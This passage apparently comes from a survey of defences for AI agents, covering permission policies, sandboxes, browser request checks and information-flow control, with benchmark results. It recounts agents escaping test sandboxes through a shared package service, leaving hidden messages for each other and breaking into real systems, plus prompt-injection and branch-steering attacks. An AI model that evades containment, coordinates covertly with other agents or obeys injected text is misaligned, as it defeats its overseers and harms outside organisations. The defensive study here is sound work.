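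In the usefulness tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could again use it to manipulate the agent.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A policy written beforehand can't specify the recipient or the amount, because the agent has to look them up. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine for such tasks. The two researchers who wrote Conseca also worked on Sapien.

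For the refund, Sapien can require the agent to list the transactions first, then make a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The same approach would let an agent open issue 745 and post only one comment. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, Sapien first allows it only to fetch the page, then writes rules for the tasks listed there. Someone who can edit the page can therefore affect those rules, but the user has already chosen to follow that page.

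Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is much harsher than Progent's test, in which the model could also resist the attack, so the results aren't comparable. Across four models, Sapien blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attack cases on AgentDojo. A plain list of permitted tools for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8%.

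Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, was harder because the attacks mostly used tools that the user's task needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for the plain list. In most of the successful attacks, the action was permitted but its content was harmful. One attacker wanted a rejected job candidate to be listed as a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent had to write that file, and no rule about its name or location could determine whether the summary was accurate.

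### Checking the policy against the request

A generated rule can still fail to match what the user meant. In the Conseca example, Alice wanted replies to urgent emails. A rule that requires the word "urgent" in the subject would block a reply to a colleague whose email was titled "Server down". Conseca attaches an explanation to each rule so that an expert can audit the rule. But here the explanation includes the same requirement, so comparing it with the rule would not reveal the mistake.

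Sapien's policies had similar faults. One checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Another specified which payment the agent could change but not who could receive it. The first kind of error blocks legitimate work, so someone will probably notice it, but the second may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

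According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a correct translation of the user's words into a formal policy would have to match what the user meant to allow in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this directly because ordinary language is ambiguous. Someone first has to define terms such as "sensitive" for the particular system. Researchers would then need a reliable way to compare the policy with the request, and a bound on how far the two could differ. All of these remain open problems.

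*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also warns that the model receiving the permissions may be the one that writes them. An attacker who manipulates that model could then use the authorisation process to gain more access. Conseca and Sapien reduce this risk by keeping untrusted text out of the first policy. They don't remove the risk of misunderstanding, and in Sapien's tests the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent.

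The paper suggests letting the user edit a readable version of the permissions, using approved templates for common tasks, or developing a formal theory of what a user's request authorises. Editing permissions takes the user's attention, and templates won't fit unusual tasks. A formal theory would be the most satisfying answer, but it needs advances in language understanding and policy theory.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

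Tight permissions can make agents less useful, though the measured losses have so far been fairly small. An agent is valuable partly because it can find an unexpected way to finish a task, and a policy written beforehand may forbid that approach.

| System | Test | Without a policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks, average of five trials | 14.0 tasks completed | 12.0 tasks completed |
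| SEAgent, with its memory component | API-Bank, correct tool calls | 73.0% | 68.3% |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 80 runs across four models | 45 tasks completed | 43 tasks completed |

Sapien also completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused little or no loss.

The objection holds for tight permissions that stay the same for every task. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, the agent completed none of the 20 tasks under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Under one that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2 on average, about as many as with Conseca, but that policy didn't stop the inappropriate forwarding.

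More detailed rules can also preserve usefulness. On Toolathlon, agents generally completed more tasks with Sapien than with a plain list of permitted tools. A model writing such a list has to allow or forbid email for the whole task, and often forbids it as a precaution, whereas Sapien can allow email to one particular person.

However, detailed rules take time to write. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 548 seconds without a policy and 679 with Sapien, a 24% increase. On AgentDojo, which has shorter tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model. Most of the added time was spent writing the policy. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar tasks.

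The small losses may also depend on the tools in the tests. A payment tool takes a recipient and an amount, which a rule can easily limit. A tool that runs any Python program takes only the program itself, and working out what that program will do is much harder. Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's general Python tool for every agent, including those without a policy, so their comparison doesn't measure any usefulness lost by removing it. Coding agents rely heavily on such tools, and their developers have to limit what a program can reach once it is running.

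## Sandboxing: what it contains and what it leaves open

An agent that can run any program needs limits that still apply while the program is running, and a sandbox supplies them. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes a sandbox as a controlled, restricted environment for code that may be untrustworthy, such as a game from an unknown developer. Whoever sets up the sandbox decides which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach, and a mechanism outside the code enforces those limits.

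The agent program checks a command against the permission list before running it, but has little control over what the command does after that. IBM's testers found that an approved command can start a program that the list would have refused. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they cover every process, however it started.

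In the Claude Code leak of 2025, the permission list let a network diagnostic run because of its name. Commands in the sandbox that Anthropic now offers for Claude Code have no direct route to the network, so the same diagnostic could have run there without sending the key anywhere.

Developers also use "sandbox" to mean a test environment, where they try out software before anyone relies on it. A test environment may have no enforced boundary. For example, a spare copy of a database on the company's ordinary network is a good place to test a report, but an agent running there may still be able to reach everything else on that network.

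A sandbox also does not limit what an agent may do with the resources it can reach. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent with limits on which reservation service it could call, but not on whose reservations it could act on. Keeping an agent from acting on other people's reservations requires permissions that fit the user and the task.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

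Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. A restricted process is an ordinary program for which the operating system refuses certain requests. Restricted processes and programs in containers both use the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape from either one.

gVisor, an extra layer for containers, reduces this risk by handling most of a program's requests itself, so that few of them reach the real kernel. A virtual machine has a kernel of its own and runs on simulated hardware, which a program called a hypervisor manages. The cost figures below are from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, which doesn't explain how anyone measured them.

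| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What has to work correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The kernel and the rules | Very low |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the container's settings | Low |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, for a small share of requests | gVisor, and the parts of the kernel it uses | Almost none for pure calculation; simple requests to the kernel take about twice as long; opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
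| Lightweight virtual machine | The physical machine | The hypervisor and the simulated devices | Starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory |
| Separate host | The network, and any services that both machines use | The network controls and those services | A second machine to pay for and maintain |

Lightweight virtual machines are fast enough for many agents. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, a long task took one model 548 seconds on average. Starting a new virtual machine for each of 100 commands would add 12.5 seconds, or about 2%. Copying in the project and installing its software would take longer, but a developer can do that once per task. NVIDIA also says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

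Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. But Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than the alternatives, because a flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device can let code out. A container's strength depends on how it is set up. The containers that IBM's testers attacked could reach the providers' internal resources.

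Running the agent on a separate host keeps it off the user's computer. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. This protects the user's computer but moves part of the risk to the provider, and the agent still has whatever accounts and network access its task requires.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox that restricts only file changes or only network access leaves a program a way around it. If the sandbox restricts which files the program can change but leaves the network open, the program can send out anything it can read. If the sandbox restricts the network but lets the program change any file, the program can alter one that other software runs automatically, such as a startup script. That software runs outside the sandbox, so it can connect to the network on the program's behalf.

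NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking changes to files outside the project folder, and blocking changes to the agent's own configuration wherever it is stored. The configuration needs special protection because it often sits inside the project folder, where the agent can normally write, and because it can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that users edit these files themselves and that the agent program never give them the option to approve changes by the agent.

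A sandboxed agent often has to log in to other services. If its credential is inside the sandbox, an attacker who controls the agent can copy the credential and use it elsewhere later. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to outgoing requests instead, as Microsoft's does for its Azure agent. Claude Code offers a similar feature, but it requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a setting Anthropic still calls experimental.

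An attacker who controls the agent can still make requests through the proxy while the agent is running, so the credential should carry few rights even if the agent can't read it. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with no credentials, or very few, and adding only those the task needs.

Sandboxes also collect leftovers, such as downloaded software, cached passwords and code from earlier projects. An attacker who gets into an old sandbox may find these or leave something behind for the next task. NVIDIA suggests creating a new environment for each task or command, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly. The agent's useful results still have to be stored somewhere, and that storage needs limits too if several agents can write to it.

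### A shipped sandbox: Claude Code

Claude Code's built-in sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read most of the computer, including files containing credentials, unless the user blocks those files. No network domains are permitted at first, and all traffic has to go through a proxy. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user for approval or, in auto mode, has a classifier decide.

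In return, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without an approval prompt. The sandbox is a better reason to skip the prompt than a harmless-looking command name, because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the command runs.

The boundary covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Blocking shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. For fully unattended work, Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary such as a container or virtual machine.

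Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Some tools, such as Docker, a program for running containers, don't work inside it, so users can exclude them. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. If the user has written a rule approving that command, the rule also covers the retry. And if the sandbox can't start because some software is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can disable retries outside the sandbox and prevent Claude Code from starting without one.

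The proxy normally checks the name of the destination without decrypting the connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that code may be able to disguise where a connection goes. Even a perfect destination check would let the agent send a secret to a permitted destination, so preventing such leaks requires controlling the data itself.

### Browser agents and the web request

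A browser agent needs a different kind of boundary because the user's browser may be logged in to email, a bank and several work accounts, and the agent can act in all of them. A sandbox around the browser protects the user's files but not those accounts.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a real attack on Operator, an OpenAI browser agent. The user asked the agent to investigate a bug report on GitHub. Text in the report led it to another website where the user was logged in, and it passed the user's private email address from that site to the attacker. Blocking an agent's navigation tool may not prevent such an attack. When Meng and colleagues tried this with a different agent, it found the blocked site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

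The ceLLMate sandbox avoids this problem because it checks the browser's requests to websites, however the agent triggers them. In the Operator attack, a policy that allowed access only to the GitHub bug report would have blocked the requests to the other website and the attacker's server.

ceLLMate divides the work among several parties:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a file that describes what each request does.
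2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that use these descriptions, such as allowing a purchase only below a certain price.
3. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the policies that fit and fills in details such as the price.
4. A browser extension checks every request against the selected policies.

The best models Meng and colleagues tested selected and filled in policies with an accuracy above 94%, but in a noticeable share of tasks the policy could still block something necessary or allow too much. ceLLMate blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against browser agents, and increased delays by 7.25% to 15%.

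ceLLMate depends on websites publishing accurate sitemaps. Meng and colleagues think they will, because developers want to protect their users and already publish similar files, such as robots.txt, which lists where search engines may look. They also assume that the agent can't open local files or change browser settings, and that the browser has no malicious extensions. ceLLMate handles one task at a time. It doesn't track whether a stranger's text influenced a request, so an attacker can still affect the content of a comment that the policy allows.

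### Allowed services, shared storage and a wrong connection

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident exposed two faulty assumptions. One was OpenAI's assumption that a permitted service would do only its intended job. During tests of their hacking ability, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which had its own internet access. They got the service to send other requests for them, which made it a confused deputy.

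OpenAI had also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes couldn't communicate. But the agents could all write to the package service, and they used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message dates from May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, and the rebuild erased the messages. But the agents could still share storage, and within days they had found another way to leave messages on the service.

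Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who notes that the messages changed how the agents that read them behaved. Green argues that personal agents could likewise pass instructions to one another through email, Slack or shared documents. A malicious instruction could then spread between agents like a computer worm, even if each agent had its own sandbox.

After discovering the incident, OpenAI required every job in the affected research environment to run in a lightweight virtual machine. It removed the package service from that environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. It also extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

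The agents sometimes reached the internet without a clever escape. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other companies whose models got from test environments into real organisations' systems that summer. Many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

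Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real. A later review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), found that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

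In the four break-ins, the faulty assumption was that the test environment had a boundary. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't disconnect it from outside systems. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment could have revealed the error beforehand. Anthropic similarly warns users of one of its sandboxing tools that the tool can start normally without having loaded their settings.

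### Will capable models defeat any sandbox?

The incidents have strengthened an old objection to sandboxes, which is that every practical sandbox relies on software that may contain undiscovered flaws. AI models are getting better at finding those flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to leave the tester in no doubt that it could. Even an ordinary feature such as a display gave the model more to attack. In the OpenAI incident, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

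An escape can also do more damage as agents gain access to more systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage has grown. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have refused a year earlier.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the OpenAI incident was a failure of complete mediation, because the network restriction did not cover the route through the package service. The paper also calls the shared storage a failure of secure information flow, and the agents' use of a download service for arbitrary requests a failure of least privilege. On this view, OpenAI applied the principles incompletely, and the incident is no reason to abandon them.

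OpenAI's technical report partly supports this reply. One of the agents that had taken over its virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only by going through the package service.

However, the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in that service. The network restriction worked only if the service behaved correctly, so the service was part of the trusted computing base. A complete list of the routes out would have included it, but listing a route doesn't fix flaws in the software that controls it. The virtual machine test is even harder to reconcile with the reply, because a flaw in the virtual machine itself can defeat a design that has no forgotten routes.

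The reply doesn't prove that anyone can build a sandbox that can hold such models while they do useful work. After any escape, an engineer can point to a route that the check missed or to a flaw in the trusted computing base. Such explanations help with repairs, but engineers could give them no matter how many sandboxes failed, so they can't show that the next one will hold.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* favours small, purpose-built components, which give an attacker less to exploit than a general-purpose package service or a virtual machine with a display. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving the strongest available models plenty of time to attack a minimal sandbox. Even if the attacks failed, the result would apply only to those models and that sandbox. The paper acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate, and must still give the agent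 enough access for its task.

Sandboxes are still useful, because most agents have no reason to attack their surroundings unless a task or an attacker gives them one. The models in the OpenAI incident were running without many of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI later found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Even a sandbox that a model could eventually defeat if it kept trying may stop an agent's mistakes and simpler attacks, and may slow an escape enough for someone to notice.

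OpenAI concluded that no single control should be considered fully reliable and that each security goal needs several independent controls. Making controls independent is difficult. In July, a single package service undermined both the network restriction and the separation between agents, so two barriers that appeared separate shared a weak point.

### The October 2026 US practices

In October 2026, three US government bodies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where most others use "AI". It defines an SI agent as a system with at least one generative model and tools that let it act towards a goal, a definition that would also fit an ordinary AI agent.

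NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, running them on single-use infrastructure where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. Where possible, agents should be able to connect only to destinations on a strict list, and any network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. Organisations should also look for places where agents could leave persistent data, and be able to stop an agent quickly.

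Single-use infrastructure would have made the message board much harder to maintain, provided each run also had its own package service. A list of permitted destinations would have helped less, because the package service was a permitted destination. The recommendation that best fits this problem is to design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A developer who assumed this would have had to consider what the agents could do with full control of the package service.

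The advice mainly covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Prompt injection therefore doesn't count, although the same network limits help against both. After an incident, the agencies want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work.

They also recommend that both people and SI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. But they would use SI systems for this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems, since a model good enough to test a sandbox may also escape it.

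## Controlling where information flows

An access rule determines whether an agent can read a file, but not where the file's contents may go. For example, an agent with separate permissions to read a sales database and use Google Search could still put confidential sales figures in a search query. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate that can only allow or refuse access. Information-flow control labels data by its origin and sensitivity, and restricts where data with each label may go.

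### Eleven attacks on real agents

The eleven published attacks mentioned earlier all involved a forbidden flow of information, but each also broke at least one other security principle. The table below lists the other principles that Christodorescu and colleagues marked as broken in 2025, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* keeps the same marks. Tamper resistance means an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base. "Human weak link" means a design has to allow for people's mistakes.

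| Attack | What went wrong | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message led the agent to hide private data in a link, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A tool meant for testing put the agent's files on the public internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Text from a stranger entered the stored memories and affected later conversations | Tamper resistance |
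| Amp | The agent could edit its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The user's terminal obeyed control codes in the model's output | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A bug report led the agent to carry personal data from one website to another | Human weak link |
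| Devin, secret leaks | Ordinary tools could send stored secrets to any server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A support ticket led the agent to send out secrets from the user's files | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A pre-approved command carried a secret key to an outside server | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to run a command copied from the page | Least privilege, human weak link |

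The totals are eleven for information flow, six for least privilege, three for complete mediation, and two each for tamper resistance and human weak link.

The written descriptions don't quite match these marks. For ChatGPT, the newer paper's text adds least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it. This isn't in the 2025 text, so the researchers seem to have revised the text without updating the table. The text on Cursor adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, while the text on Operator lists only information flow. In the newer text, the counts are seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for human weak link, with information flow still at eleven.

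That perfect score partly reflects a broad definition. The researchers count untrusted text flowing in as well as secrets flowing out. In Devin's exposed-ports case, for example, they object that the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. By that definition, any successful indirect prompt injection would break the principle. The score is therefore weak evidence that information-flow control would have stopped all eleven attacks, though it does show that labels have to cover both directions.

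### Labels and how they combine

A label can have an integrity part, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality part, which records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies such labels to everything an agent handles, building on a mathematical model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

Propagation is the rule for labelling data that an agent derives from other data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If the sources have reader sets R₁ and R₂, only people in both sets, R₁ ∩ R₂, may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

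Two kinds of deliberate exception make these rules workable. Declassification releases confidential data to more readers, as when a company publishes its average salary. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, as when a user reads a to-do list from a stranger and tells the agent to carry it out. Someone with the right authority has to make these decisions, and an attacker must not be able to trigger them.

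The policy then specifies which labels a tool call needs. Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks. The trusted-action check allows a call only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The permitted-flow check allows data to go out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

### A file, a web page and an email

Suppose Ana asks her agent to compare the salary budget with a pay survey on a website and email the comparison to Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the budget. The web page is public, and a stranger may have planted text in it. The agent's context is everything its model has read so far.

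| Step | Context label after the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read | None needed |
| The agent reads the budget | Trusted; Ana and Ben | Allowed |
| The agent reads the web page | Untrusted; Ana and Ben | Allowed |
| The agent tries to email Ben | Unchanged | Passes permitted flow, fails trusted action |
| The agent tries to email an outside address | Unchanged | Fails both checks |

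Requiring both checks would block the email to Ben, although Ana asked for it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires tools that send data out to pass only one of the two, so its policy would allow Ben's email. Both policies would block the email to the outside address. The looser policy therefore keeps the budget inside the company, but a hostile page could still influence what Ben reads.

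The order of the steps matters too. Before the agent opens the web page, its context is trusted, so the looser policy would let it email the budget even to an outside accountant. At that point, only Ana's request and her own file have influenced the agent, so she presumably wants the accountant to have the budget.

### When everything carries every label

Suppose the agent then reads Ana's private calendar and a letter from her lawyer. The context label becomes untrusted, with Ana as the only permitted reader, and reading more can never make it less restrictive. Ana then asks the agent to wish Ben a happy birthday. The greeting contains nothing from the budget, the calendar or the letter, but the model wrote it with all of them in its context, so it gets the same label and fails both checks.

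Researchers call this label explosion. A label is useful only if it distinguishes data that may leave from data that may not, but here the greeting and the budget have the same labels. The monitor can either block both, which makes the agent useless, or refer both to Ana, who will soon approve messages without reading them.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacker. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When they added labels and policy checks without changing how the agent worked, it completed 37.5% and 20.0%. The completion rate for travel tasks didn't fall, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaked.

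### CaMeL: planning before reading

If the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text, instructions injected in that text stay out of its context. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which has tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name and never sees their contents.

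This design had a flaw. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. The quarantined model has to read the email to find the address, and text in the email can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the reminder there, following exactly the plan it made.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the two models and adds tracking of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles such a request:

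1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: get the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from.
3. At the second step, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as derived from the email and therefore as potentially untrusted.
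4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the message goes out. If not, the user can decide.

Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The text can still change a value the program uses, which the policies are meant to catch. Someone has to write those policies, and Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them.

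### FIDES: hiding data until the planner needs it

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which plans one action at a time and lets the planning model read untrusted data, though doing so can restrict the actions the agent may take afterward.

1. Every tool result arrives with labels, which can apply to individual fields. An email's date may be trusted while its body is untrusted.
2. If showing a field to the planning model would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
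3. The model can pass that name to a tool. FIDES inserts the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
4. The model can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into another variable.
5. If the planning model needs to see the contents itself, it can open the variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label.
6. Before each call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and blocks anything that breaks it.

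In Ana's case, a quarantined model could write the comparison while the budget and the web page stay in variables. The policy could require the decision to send and the recipient's address to be trusted, but allow an untrusted message body. The email to Ben and the birthday greeting would then both pass, because the context would still be clean. An email containing the budget would still fail the permitted-flow check if the recipient was outside the company.

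FIDES can also limit how much hidden text reveals. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planning model can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, and a policy can let the agent act on that answer because a single bit can't contain an instruction. The answer can still be false, though, so an attacker's email could get a fake meeting added to the calendar.

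Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking guarantees explicit secrecy. This property rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can read, but the outsider might still infer something from the agent's choices. For example, an outsider who sees the agent book a meeting room can guess something about the private email that prompted the booking. The stronger standard of noninterference would prevent such inferences, but the agent could then do almost nothing visible after reading a secret.

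### What these defences cost

In tests with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and no attacks succeeded when FIDES also checked policies. However, the researchers labelled a type of field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels covered every attack they tested. Developers have to label data without knowing where the next attack will come from.

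FIDES recovered part of the usefulness lost to label explosion. With policy checks, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, far fewer than the ordinary agent but more than the agent with only labels. It completed 41% of the travel tasks, fewer than either of the other agents, partly because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the stronger model o1, it completed 68%.

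Hiding data from an agent can also change what it decides. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent picked out a transaction because the amount was high and changed the password without opening the hidden subject line. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, but the agent had skipped information that a person would probably have checked.

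Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to information-flow control. Real products usually ask a person before any consequential action, but researchers have compared protected agents that can't ask for approval with unprotected agents that don't need it. Kolluri's team therefore counted how many approvals agents needed. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can choose steps that won't need approval. The results below are for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

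| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With a capable model, the protected agents completed more tasks than the ordinary one, and Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will reject every malicious request, but testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Fewer prompts might make people more careful, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this.

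Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by asking for endorsement. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. That single decision is riskier, because Prudentia then treats every instruction in the email as trusted, including any that the user overlooked or the display hid. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of endorsement prompts to future work.

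The agents also need more model calls. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents with labels alone, 1.5 to 3.3 with FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 with Prudentia, depending on the kind of task. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

On the browser benchmark WASP, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the benchmark's users only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading anything a stranger has written.

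### Plans for an unseen screen

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES rely on tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends email. An agent that operates a computer by clicking has no such tools, and it normally checks the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model first writes a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen, and a second model then checks the screen and identifies which branch applies.

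These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system, CaMeL-NOVA, kept up to 57% of the best models' performance. That is a large loss, but some small open models performed up to 19% better with the plan than without it.

An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent may follow its plan, click on the advertisement and land on the attacker's website, even though the advertisement contains no instructions.

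*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called COBRA. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planning model attaches limits to each branch of its plan, such as which websites it may contact and what values it may submit. Proxies then check every web request and MCP tool call against the current branch's limits. If the user's request leaves out an important value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the plan starts.

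In the researchers' own benchmark, branch steering succeeded in 67 of 74 attacks on an ordinary agent and 65 of 74 on CaMeL-NOVA. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of its usefulness when there was no attack. CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's policies on data, so its result is weak evidence of how the full CaMeL would do. The same team designed the attacks and the defence. On four benchmarks from other researchers, which are a more independent test, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

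COBRA doesn't check whether what the screen shows is true. If the user has authorised either of two outcomes depending on what a page shows, someone who controls the page can still choose between them.

### Two rules of thumb

Few developers will build a labelling system for every agent, but two simpler rules approximate one. The first is to avoid giving an agent all three parts of what Willison named the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and external communication. Anyone who controls the untrusted content may be able to make an agent with all three send out the private data.

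The rule covers Ana's agent, which has access to the budget, the web page and an email account. It also covers the Claude Code leak, if the developer realises that a network diagnostic is a form of communication. It doesn't cover damage that doesn't involve stealing data. For example, if an agent reads customers' messages and can delete their records, a hostile message could make it delete the wrong record even if the agent has no way to contact anyone outside.

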